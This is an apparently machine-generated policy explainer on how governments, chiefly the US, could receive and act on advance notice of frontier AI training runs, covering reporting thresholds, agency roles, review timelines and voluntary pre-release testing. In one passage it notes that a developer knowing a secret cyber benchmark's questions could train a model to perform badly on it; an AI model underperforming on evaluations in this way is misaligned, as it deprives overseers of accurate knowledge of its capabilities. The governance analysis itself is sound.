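# How governments would act on early notice of a frontier AI training run

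## What a report of a training run tells a government

A frontier training run is the computation that produces an AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. It uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, in data centers that the developer owns or rents, and few companies can afford one. Governments have mostly heard about these runs afterwards. Belfield (2025) writes in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that, until about a year before he wrote, states first learned of a powerful new model from the company's blog post.

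Early notice means information that reaches a government before or during a training run. It could come from the developer or from a compute provider, the company that rents out or operates the chips. Early notice is appealing because nobody can prepare for a model they have not heard of. But the report that carries the notice is useful only if someone reads it and has the right and the means to act on it. How much they can do depends first on what the report contains, which varies a good deal with who files it and when.

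### From booked chips to a released model

A developer starts by securing the chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) estimates that training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010. Most developers therefore rent chips from cloud companies, though some of the largest own their data centers or are closely tied to one provider. Developers plan, run internal checks and assess risks before committing that much money, so a good deal of paperwork already exists by this point.

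The next stage is pretraining. The training software feeds the model an enormous body of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that store what it learns, so that it predicts the data better. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. A checkpoint is a working model even though training is not finished, so anyone who has one can test it, and anyone who steals one has the model. The developer then trains the model further, on examples of good answers and by rewarding it for completing tasks. This can change its abilities substantially, so a government that tests a checkpoint from the end of pretraining has not yet tested the product.

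After that, the developer's own staff start using the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) collects what outsiders know about how long internal use lasts before a model is announced or released. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on April 7. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks, which is the only firm figure for that model, and the internal period may well have been longer. Because Mythos Preview was skilled at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, Anthropic did not plan to put it on general sale.

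Most AI rules apply when a model is released, which can happen late or never. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts this with the rules for drug companies, which must file trial protocols and results with the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing.

In principle, a government could learn of a model when someone builds or books the cluster, when the developer settles its plan, after the chips have run at full capacity for a month, when staff start working with the model, or when the developer releases it to the public. Early on, the government would have plenty of time but nothing to test, while by release it would have a model to test but little time.

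### The provider's report and the developer's report

If a cloud company files the report, it can draw on billing information and basic technical data on how its hardware is running. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that the company could probably develop methods to use this information to tell a large training run from other work, such as serving a finished model to users, and to estimate how much compute the customer has used. Without direct access to the customer's code and data, it could not establish what data the model trains on or whether the developer has run a particular safety test. Further research might let customers prove such facts without revealing the rest. Heim and colleagues also list evasion as an open problem, since a customer who wants to hide a training run might disguise it as other work.

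The provider can report a name, a quantity of computing and some dates. That is enough for an official to contact the customer, and it is useful to have this information from someone other than the developer. It does not show whether the model will be good at designing a pathogen. When a developer supplies its own computing, as Meta mostly does, the report is no longer independent. Heim and colleagues want reporting duties to cover internal supply, so that a company can't avoid them by not counting itself as a customer, but the company would still be reporting on itself.

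The developer knows far more. Belfield lists what it could share before a run begins:

- the expected start and end dates, and the expected compute
- a description of the training data, for instance how much biological sequence data it contains
- the capability the company expects, and whether this comes near any of its own risk thresholds
- how it will watch for dangerous capabilities during training
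- where the cluster is, who owns it and how the company protects it
- who will evaluate the model, with what resources and for how many weeks.

Reporting a training run seems unlikely to burden companies much, since they already hold all the information required. With early notice, a government testing institute can keep staff free for the month when training ends, and a national cyber agency can help defend the cluster against spies during the run. Companies may resist publishing dates and compute because competitors could use them to infer costs and release plans, but that is mostly an argument for telling the government privately.

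Belfield also suggests a consistency check. Scaling laws, the observed regularities that link compute and data to performance, imply that a run's duration, compute, data and expected capability should be roughly proportional. A company that reports an enormous run but expects a modest model would need to explain the mismatch. The check would catch a careless or evasive filing. It is much less useful when a model's capabilities surprise its own developer, because expected capability, the most important item in the report, is a forecast, and Belfield grants that even the best predictions will sometimes miss. Before training starts, the developer can report its intentions and guesses, and both may change during the run.

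Heim and colleagues warn that self-reporting by AI companies may not always be reliable. A government would do well to collect reports from both developers and compute providers and compare the compute figures. Although a provider's usage records cannot show what a model is for, they can show that a developer has left out a run.

### The reporting duty of 2024

The United States briefly worked on something like this. On October 30, 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that perform well, or easily could, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls and industrial surveys, issued a first mandatory survey on January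 26, 2024. According to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024), the department would not name the companies that had to answer, and the answers are confidential by law.

In September 2024 BIS proposed to make the survey an ongoing requirement. The draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) is detailed enough to show how early notice would work.

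BIS's proposed rule covered any "U.S. person", meaning citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone located in the country. It required a report for any training run of more than 10^26 operations, or any computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and networking fast enough (over 300 gigabits per second) to work as one machine. BIS thought between zero and 15 companies would qualify. It planned a separate survey, with a threshold of 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The separate threshold fits a caution in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) that compute is a good rough proxy for risk in general-purpose frontier models but not necessarily in systems with narrow abilities.

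A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical peak, performs 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days. Real runs achieve perhaps a third of the peak, so the same number of operations would take about five weeks.

Filing meant sending an email. By April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, a company would list every such run or cluster that it planned for the following six months. BIS would then send questions, covering at least these subjects:

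- training activities, current and planned, and their physical and cyber security
- who owns the model weights and how the company protects them
- the results of red-teaming, that is, deliberate attempts to find dangerous or faulty behaviour
- anything else that bears on safety, reliability or national security.

The company had 30 days to answer, 14 to repair an incomplete filing and 7 to respond to requests for clarification.

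A developer that plans to start a run on May 1 might notify BIS on April 15. If BIS sends its questions the same day, the answers are due on May 15, two weeks into training. The draft set no deadline for BIS to send the questions and no waiting period, a legally fixed time after a report during which the reported activity may not go ahead. A run that the company decided on in late April and finished in June would first appear in the July filing, if at all, when it was already over. Frontier runs need long planning, so companies would probably have reported most of them in advance under the six-month horizon. But the government would still have learned of a run well before it learned anything useful about the model.

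BIS was trying to survey industry, not to build an early warning system, and a quarterly schedule suits a survey. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain controls over domestic industry, including the power to collect information for studies of what it can supply for national defense. BIS said it wanted to find out whether defense suppliers could get these models, how reliable and secure the models were, and what adversaries might do with them.

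There is a further gap. BIS announced the plan, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), as a duty on both kinds of company. On a plain reading of the draft, though, a cloud company would report that it had a large cluster, and only the customer would report the run. The independent check on compute was missing. (Commerce dealt with foreign customers of cloud companies in a different proposal.)

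Industry groups had already objected to the reporting requirement in January 2024, arguing that government review would slow innovation. This objection is weak if it is about paperwork, because BIS estimated that reporting would take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if all fifteen companies reported. Confidentiality is a stronger concern, since BIS itself described the information as extremely sensitive and asked the public how to store it.

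### Whether any such duty exists now

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, in January 2025, before BIS had made its rule final. This ended the instruction to collect the reports, but it did not repeal the Defense Production Act, a statute under which the government may still have the power to demand them.

As of early December 2026, apparently no other American rule requires developers to announce a domestic training run in advance. The only way to support this claim is to check each rule that might require it.

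Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, sets up voluntary access to certain models shortly before release. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the order states expressly that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. California's frontier AI law has been in force since January 2026. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main duties under it, including published safety frameworks, incident reports and quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. The law covers a developer as soon as it starts a training run above 10^26 operations, but none of the six duties is to give notice of the run. The laws of New York and Illinois cover similar ground, according to the American Enterprise Institute's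 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union does have a notification duty.

The White House's voluntary accord with leading AI companies does not fill the gap either. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the milestones that officials and companies set on December 3, which concern outside auditors, internal controls and board review. The administration's Super Intelligence Force, which must send the president recommendations on overseeing AI, is considering mandatory reporting. But MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes a plan that centers on incidents, meaning things that have already gone wrong.

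Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would have models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to regulating training itself. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models by agreement with developers, require companies to stay within limits on the inputs to model development. CAISI could hardly enforce those limits without knowing about training runs. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, October 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

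For now, then, a federal official who hears about a domestic run in advance most likely hears because the company chose to mention it.

### What can follow from a report

A government that receives a report of a training run has a few options. It can test the model, or open a national-security review of who is behind the run and who might be spying on it. It can help the developer protect the weights, or restrict the run or the use of the resulting model. It can also take no action.

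The law treats knowing about a training run very differently from being able to act on it. A power to receive information lets an agency demand filings and answers to questions. A power to obtain access lets officials examine the system itself, for instance by testing a checkpoint on their own terms. A power to stop lets them delay or forbid the developer's work. An agency can have one of these powers without the others. The BIS draft used only the power to receive information. The Defense Production Act goes somewhat further on paper, since it also lets officials inspect records and premises and take sworn testimony. But the government would have to argue in court that this includes running its own experiments on an unreleased model, and the right to inspect a data center does not include the right to switch it off. Anthropic's draft federal bill deliberately keeps the powers separate. Baker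 Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, which could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and only on narrow grounds.

Every response except inaction needs people and a procedure as well as legal power. Testing needs access to the model (by consent or compulsion), evaluators who are available in the right month, and an agreed way to hand over the checkpoint. A security review needs jurisdiction over the customer or the transaction, analysts with clearances, and a rule about who passes the report to them. Helping developers protect weights takes less compulsion, since they have their own reasons to want the help, but an agency still needs authority to share what it knows about attackers, available engineers, and a contact at the company who can act on the advice.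 An order to stop needs explicit legal grounds, officials who can judge a forecast of what an unfinished model will do, and a decision process that finishes before the run does. Inaction needs none of these, so it is the default when any of them is missing.

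## Who would receive the report, and with what staff and procedures

If a cloud company wants to tell the US government that a customer has booked a cluster for a run of more than 10^26 operations, no agency is responsible for receiving the report, although several do similar work. Under the 2024 draft rule, the company would have emailed the report to BIS.

### From the inbox to a decision

A developer would probably contact CAISI. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware, May 2026) reports that the five leading American developers (Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic) have all agreed to let CAISI test models before release, so each presumably has a contact there. A cloud company that builds no models has no such arrangement. The agreements also cover only models headed for release, not plans to train them.

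Executive Order 14409 divides related work among seven bodies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Treasury leads a clearinghouse for information on AI-related vulnerabilities and threats, with the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House; the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. The Treasury also leads on a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models, with the NSA, CISA, the Pentagon, the president's science adviser and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISI. The NSA leads on a classified benchmark and on voluntary access to models before release.

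A planned training run fits none of these tasks well. The clearinghouse handles flaws and threats, and reserving a computing cluster is neither. The access arrangement applies to covered frontier models, which officials identify by measuring cyber capabilities, and they cannot do that before the model exists. An official at any of the seven could still accept the report and pass it on, but would be acting on their own initiative.

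Someone then has to check that the report is complete. BIS would have given companies 14 days to correct a deficient filing, which only makes sense if there is a list of what a filing must contain. A voluntary message has no required contents. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines what each provision of OpenAI's June 2026 plan for federal legislation would need in order to work. For reports of safety incidents, it lists a defined threshold, a reporting deadline, a named recipient and confidentiality rules. Defining the threshold alone can take years. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

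A training run should be easier to define, because the test is whether it exceeds 10^26 operations, though companies could still argue about whether a pause and a restart make two runs. Judging whether the report's contents are plausible is the harder part of a first reading. Belfield's consistency check requires a reader who knows how models scale. CAISI is the civilian agency most likely to employ one, but nobody has publicly given it the task.

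The agency that receives a report would then ask follow-up questions. BIS planned to use the Defense Production Act to compel answers, while CAISI can only request them. A developer that values its relationship with CAISI will often reply, but it may decide not to volunteer a report next time. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies in the voluntary framework may face more probing questions about architecture, training data and red-teaming results. A cloud company would often be unable to answer such questions.

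If the answers suggest that the developer expects a model good at breaking into networks, the Commerce Department would want the NSA's opinion. CAISI's staff would need clearances to receive classified material, and agencies outside Commerce would need channels for contributing to its work. Khan finds that neither exists in usable form and thinks that fixing this may be harder than gathering the intelligence. The developer may also object if the agency it gave its secrets to shares them with several others. The Congressional Research Service adds that a federal store of sensitive model details would attract attackers.

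Finally, someone has to decide what to do, and the most senior candidate is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whom President Trump put in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the September order directing agencies to use it.) Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and has no background in the technology industry, as AFP noted in *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026). The vice chairs listed in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering, and the federal personnel office. Such a group could bring the right people together quickly.

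The Force's known assignment, though, is to write a report for the president within 120 days, or by about February 1, 2027, counting from October 4. It will review how companies currently report breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account of its charter that Cybernews relayed in *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. The Force is also considering a reporting duty that would cover breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times. A training run that is going to plan is not an incident of any of these kinds. The White House has released few details, so the Force may have duties that outsiders don't know about. Nothing public gives Clayton or anyone else the job of deciding what to do about a run. An under secretary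 for AI security might take on that job, but the post has only been proposed.

### The time available

Even if every step is assigned, the steps have to fit within the run. A cluster at BIS's threshold would take 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, and about 29 days at a more realistic 40 percent utilisation. If a developer filed on the morning the 29-day run began, and BIS sent its questions within the hour, the 30 days allowed for answers would end the day after the run finished.

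The six-month planning horizon would often have produced an earlier filing. One developer might file on April 15 and include a run that starts on June 1. Another might decide on a run in late April, just after filing, and start it on May 1. Both run at 40 percent utilisation. This example assumes that BIS needs two weeks to read a filing and write its questions, and that the companies use all the time they have. It also assumes that BIS spots a gap in the answers the day they arrive, and then wants one point clarified.

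| Step | Run in the April plan (June 1 to June 30) | Run decided after the April filing (May 1 to May 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Company notifies BIS | April 15, 47 days before the start | July 15, 46 days after the end |
| BIS sends its questions | April 29 | July 29 |
| Answers fall due | May 29, 3 days before the start | August 28, 90 days after the end |
| Company fills the gap | June 12, day 11 of the run | September 11, 104 days after the end |
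| Company clarifies | June 19, day 18 of the run | September 18, 111 days after the end |

With the run as planned, officials would receive the company's first answers just before training starts. If those answers were inadequate, officials would still have 11 days to consult other agencies, reach a decision and act on it. At full speed, the run would end by about June 13, before the company had clarified anything.

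The procedure is useless as a warning of the unplanned run. Three such runs would fit back to back between two filing dates, so if they start at random times, a filing date falls during only about one in three of them. Even then, the run ends before the 30 days allowed for answers are up.

These are hard cases, and longer runs are easier to catch. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations on the same cluster would take about 145 days, so at least one filing date would fall within it, and the first answers would usually arrive before it ended. But that depends on developers not building faster clusters, since one five times as fast would bring the run back to 29 days.

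Late notice also has some value, because a company doesn't release a model as soon as the main computation ends. If a company used its model internally for only about six weeks, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, a notice 46 days after the end of training would reach BIS at about the time the company announced the model, when the government could learn of it from the news. If the company tested the model for longer, officials would still have a few weeks to ask for access, but it would be too late to guard the cluster or reserve testers.

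Most of the delay comes from the quarterly calendar and the exchange of questions. A better rule could remove much of that delay, but there would still be too few qualified people to read and act on the answers.

### Money and people

A handful of analysts could read the reports, since BIS expected at most 15 companies to qualify, which makes no more than 60 quarterly filings a year. It would cost more to keep specialists available when needed to judge a filing and then test the model or advise on how to protect it.

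CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At an assumed $250,000 a year per specialist, including overheads, that would pay for 40 specialists and leave nothing for computing or secure rooms. Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill H.R. 9363 would give CAISI $20 million a year, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the real need would be closer to $100 million. He had earlier proposed that figure in an amendment but withdrew it because he thought nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need.

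Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed at the same hearing that CAISI could use more. He said that people who can test frontier models can easily earn more in industry, and that he hopes to bring them in for limited tours of duty. Khan likewise expects scarce staff and classified computing to cost more than ordinary computing power, since testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. Khan points out that special hiring powers would let CAISI recruit faster but wouldn't close the pay gap. Tours of duty also bring in people who have just left the companies they will assess, or who will soon return to them, so the government would need rules on recusal.

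The United Kingdom spends about eight times as much on UK AISI as the United States spends on its center for AI safety, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, from November 2026, which implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million a year. That budget lets UK AISI keep more testers ready for a model that a developer has told it about, but it too depends on developers' agreement and could not compel them to report. The European Union's AI Office has a stronger legal position because it is part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The law therefore specifies who receives a developer's notification there.

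Congress has never passed a law establishing CAISI, so the administration can rename it, move it or give it other work largely as it likes. The administration has renamed it twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Obernolte's bill, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June 2026, would establish the center in law.

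The center has also gone through directors quickly. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lasted four days in April 2026. The White House removed him after it realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* account cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall followed and resigned in July. A department official said everyone had understood from the outset that Fall's appointment was interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Since then Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been the center's acting head. In November the Associated Press found that CAISI still had no permanent leader and was no longer publishing its research.

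It is not even clear to whom the staff answer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, to manage the center jointly with him in the spring. By October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to work under the two men, according to reporting by The Information that appears in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. A month later two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report to one of its offices informally. Cairncross then left the government, and the administration chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him. (The source for this is Al-Ahed News' *Pentagon Official Kirsten Davies Named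 New US National Cyber Director*, a partisan outlet that draws on Axios.)

An early notice that reaches CAISI may now get to someone with real influence quickly instead of waiting in a Commerce inbox. Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that it could also bring prominence and money. But critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. That worry seems fair when the reporting line is informal, because nobody outside can tell who saw a report or who decided not to act on it.

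CISA, another possible recipient, would be a natural place to send a report about a cluster that needs defending. But it has had no confirmed director since January 2025, and President Trump did not nominate one, Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio, until November 9, 2026. MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir’s LoSapio to Lead CISA* reports that, by House Democrats' count, the administration has fired, sidelined or pushed out nearly 1,000 CISA employees. According to TechCentral.ie's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort*, many of CISA's partners in critical infrastructure no longer trust it to help them, and the White House appears to be sidelining it in a key AI security initiative.

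The Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, did not specifically request money for it in its 2027 budget. The Congressional Research Service notes more broadly that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations, so it is unclear how agencies will pay for the new work. An agency that also had to handle reports of training runs would have to take staff from other duties.

### Who should see which part

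So far the report has travelled as one document. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, argue for dividing it up. Their scheme has three kinds of information, and they match each to its readers:

- Development and deployment, which includes current and upcoming training runs, goes to government only. A developer would describe the architecture, compute, data, training objectives and techniques. For cybersecurity it would add the hardware, the cloud providers and the locations of the data centers.
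- Risks and harms, such as test results, incidents and evidence of dangerous abilities, go to government, to independent experts and to other developers.
- Mitigations, meaning safeguards and internal controls, go to the same wider group.

Other developers receive information only if they submit reports themselves. The scheme is meant to let companies learn from each other's accidents without revealing commercial secrets. Several of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, so they had reason to take the fear of leaks seriously. They concede that some safety measures are also commercial secrets, such as a new method for making a model follow instructions.

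Kolt and colleagues also set four tests for any government body that receives the information. The body must be able to protect the information, must be able to understand it, needs the resources and legal authority to respond, and should be independent enough to respond impartially. No American agency clearly passes all four today. CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026, which is evidence of competence, but it has no power to give orders, and its independence is now in dispute. The NSA has experience keeping secrets and understands cyberattacks, but supervising domestic companies is not its job. BIS had the authority to demand answers but no settled way to store them safely.

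Because there may be no single body with all these qualities, Kolt and colleagues suggest dividing the information among agencies, with cyber matters going to a cyber agency and biological ones to a biosecurity agency. A developer could also disclose a dangerous capability only to some officials.

This works well for test results but is harder to apply to a run that has not started, because nobody yet knows what the model will be good at. A notice that mentions a large amount of biological sequence data could go straight to biosecurity specialists, but most notices would describe only a general-purpose model and a quantity of compute, so the government needs one office that reads every notice first and brings in specialists when it has a reason to. The office should be small because it would hold a complete list of planned frontier runs, which would be a target for spies.

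Kolt and colleagues ask whether a developer should report a fixed number of days before deployment or when a model crosses some threshold of capability or risk, but they leave the question open. A capability threshold comes too late for early notice, because the developer has to train the model before it can cross one. The trigger has to be something visible before training begins, such as the booking of a cluster or the decision to start the run.

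### A written response procedure

Khan's requirements for incident reports (threshold, clock, recipient, confidentiality) carry over to training runs with little change, but they deal mainly with getting information in. For the government's side of the exchange, the timetable above suggests what else officials would have to write down in advance:

- one office that receives reports, with a deputy and a monitored address
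- a standard form, so that the company answers the predictable questions when it files
- deadlines for the government as well as for the company
- a list of who may see which parts of a report, with clearances already in place
- criteria for sending a report on for testing, a security review or help with protection
- the name of the official who decides, and what happens if that official misses the deadline.

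The standard form would save the most time. In 2024, BIS listed in its draft the subjects it would ask about, but it planned to wait for a filing before sending questions. If the company supplied those answers with its notice, the process would be up to 30 days shorter.

Requiring developers to file when they decide on a run, rather than quarterly, would help almost as much. Suppose the developer that decided on a run in late April and started on May 1 made its decision on April 20 and had to file within two days, with the standard answers attached. The office would read the filing and send any further questions by April 27. The company would have a week to reply, until May 4, and the official would decide by May 11, day 10 of a 29-day run. Under the quarterly system, the first notice would not arrive until July 15. At full speed, less than two days of the run would be left by May 11, so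 for the fastest clusters the company would have to file even earlier.

The procedures should specify what happens if the government misses a review deadline. For tests before release, OpenAI's June plan would have let the developer release the model without penalty if CAISI ran out of time because it lacked staff or hardware. Khan objects that such a rule binds companies least when the agency is most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. An extension would make sense for a training run only if the law let the government delay its start, so a missed deadline should at least send the file to a more senior official.

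Officials would also have to record any decision to take no action, with their reasons and a date to review it. The end of pretraining is an obvious date, because by then there is a model to test and officials can check the developer's forecast of its abilities.

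## Testing the model before release

Testing a new model is the most direct way to learn what it can do. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, test models only by agreement, so early notice leads to a test only if the developer consents.

### How a report becomes a test

Suppose a cloud company tells CAISI that a customer has booked a cluster from June 1 for a run of more than 10^26 operations. CAISI then knows the customer's name and some dates, but it has nothing to test because nobody has trained the model yet. A few weeks later, there will be checkpoints on the cloud company's disks, but they belong to the customer, and the company would lose customers if it copied their files for the government. So CAISI has to go to the developer for the model.

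| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | CAISI asks the developer about the run | CAISI can ask, but the developer need not answer |
| Access | The two sides settle dates, secrecy and who may see the results | Both |
| Delivery | The developer provides a checkpoint or a finished model | The developer |
| Evaluation | Testers try the model on dangerous tasks | The testers, within the agreed terms |
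| Findings | Testers tell the developer and other agencies what they found | The testers, within the agreed terms |
| Changes | The developer retrains the model, adds safeguards, delays it or releases it as it is | The developer |

The government controls only the evaluation and the findings, and only after the developer has delivered something to test. If the developer refuses at any earlier step, the process ends.

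What testers can learn depends on which version of the model the developer gives them. Developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add a classifier, a separate program that screens what goes in and out. A government worried about national security needs to test the model with these safeguards on, to see how well they hold, and with them off, to see what the model could do for someone who got past them or stole the weights. A developer that offered only the public version could truthfully say it had cooperated, but the testers would learn little about what the model could do without safeguards.

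Early notice helps mostly because the slow steps can start sooner. If CAISI hears of the run in May, it can settle the access terms while the model is still training and ask for a checkpoint at the end of pretraining. Testers could practise on the checkpoint and then repeat only the important tests on the finished model. If CAISI first hears of the model three weeks before release, all six steps have to fit into those three weeks. The developer's changes come last, so they lose the most time. A company can probably adjust a classifier in a few days, but retraining a model to remove a dangerous behaviour would take longer, so a company with a launch date will prefer to adjust the classifier.

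### What CAISI has agreed with developers

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic to match new instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements allow CAISI to test models before release, assess them again afterwards and do joint research with the companies. The Commerce Department has made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI.

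Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to the announcement. This is the best evidence that the voluntary arrangement works, because no law requires them to do it.

CAISI's count of more than 40 completed evaluations is harder to interpret. It includes advanced models that were unreleased at the time, but CAISI did not say how many, and the agreements also cover tests of models already on sale. CAISI also did not say how often a developer changed a model because of what testers found. The count shows that CAISI has practice, which is useful, but not that testing has made any particular release safer.

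Evaluators from other agencies can join the tests. They also give regular feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of experts from across government that CAISI convenes. Much of what the government knows about weapons is secret, and a nuclear specialist can't type the most revealing questions into a company's ordinary servers, so the agreements allow testing in classified environments. The taskforce partly addresses Khan's complaint about missing channels between agencies, at least for models CAISI already has.

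If a report concerned a company outside the five, CAISI would have no terms in place with that company. It would have to negotiate them during the run, when the company's lawyers and engineers have other work to do. Meta, for example, develops frontier models but was not among the five in May.

Outsiders now see less of this work. In June, White House officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, as cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

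### The framework under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Its third section created a second route to testing and gave the agencies 60 days to build it. The section names NIST, CAISI's parent body, but not CAISI itself.

The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measure how good a model is at cyberattacks and related work. They also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon.

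Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model "under development" is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can use it to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

The phrase "under development" is the closest thing in current federal policy to a channel for early notice, since it would let a developer ask officials about a model in the middle of a run. In the first week, officials could only discuss the developer's forecast. With a late checkpoint, they could run the benchmark, but further training could still push the model from below the threshold to above it, so a careful developer would ask twice.

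The developer also can't easily work out alone whether its model falls under the framework. The threshold is classified, and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies want to know early whether a model is likely to be covered, so they have a practical reason to come forward before it is finished. A cloud company has no such reason, and the order gives it no role in the inquiry.

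The government's testing period lasts at most 30 days and ends when trusted partners receive the model, even if the public release comes later. If a developer plans to give a model to partners on October 1 and to the public on November 1, the period begins no earlier than September 1 and ends on October 1. A developer that gives the government its model only four days before partners receive it has still taken part. The order does not require the developer to wait for the results, and it expressly creates no licensing requirement.

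The framework also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen. Testing such a model before release would depend on CAISI's agreements, which are broader.

The White House announced on August 3 that the framework had been ready by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials went over the finished version with companies the next day. They did not plan to publish it and would show the details only to companies taking part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Many observers had expected to read the framework because the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

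CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was unpublished as of September 10. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models it covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have released it since.

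There is a decent argument for keeping the benchmark's questions and threshold secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and an attacker who knew the threshold would learn what the NSA regards as dangerous. Neither is a reason for the government to withhold the name of the office that takes inquiries, or how long a reply takes. A cloud company with something to report, or a new developer that wasn't at the August meeting, needs that information.

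### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra just as the framework was created. On August 7, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "critical", the top level on its own scale of cyber risk, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). OpenAI confirmed that level on September 1, as described in its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and began giving selected organisations access on September 3.

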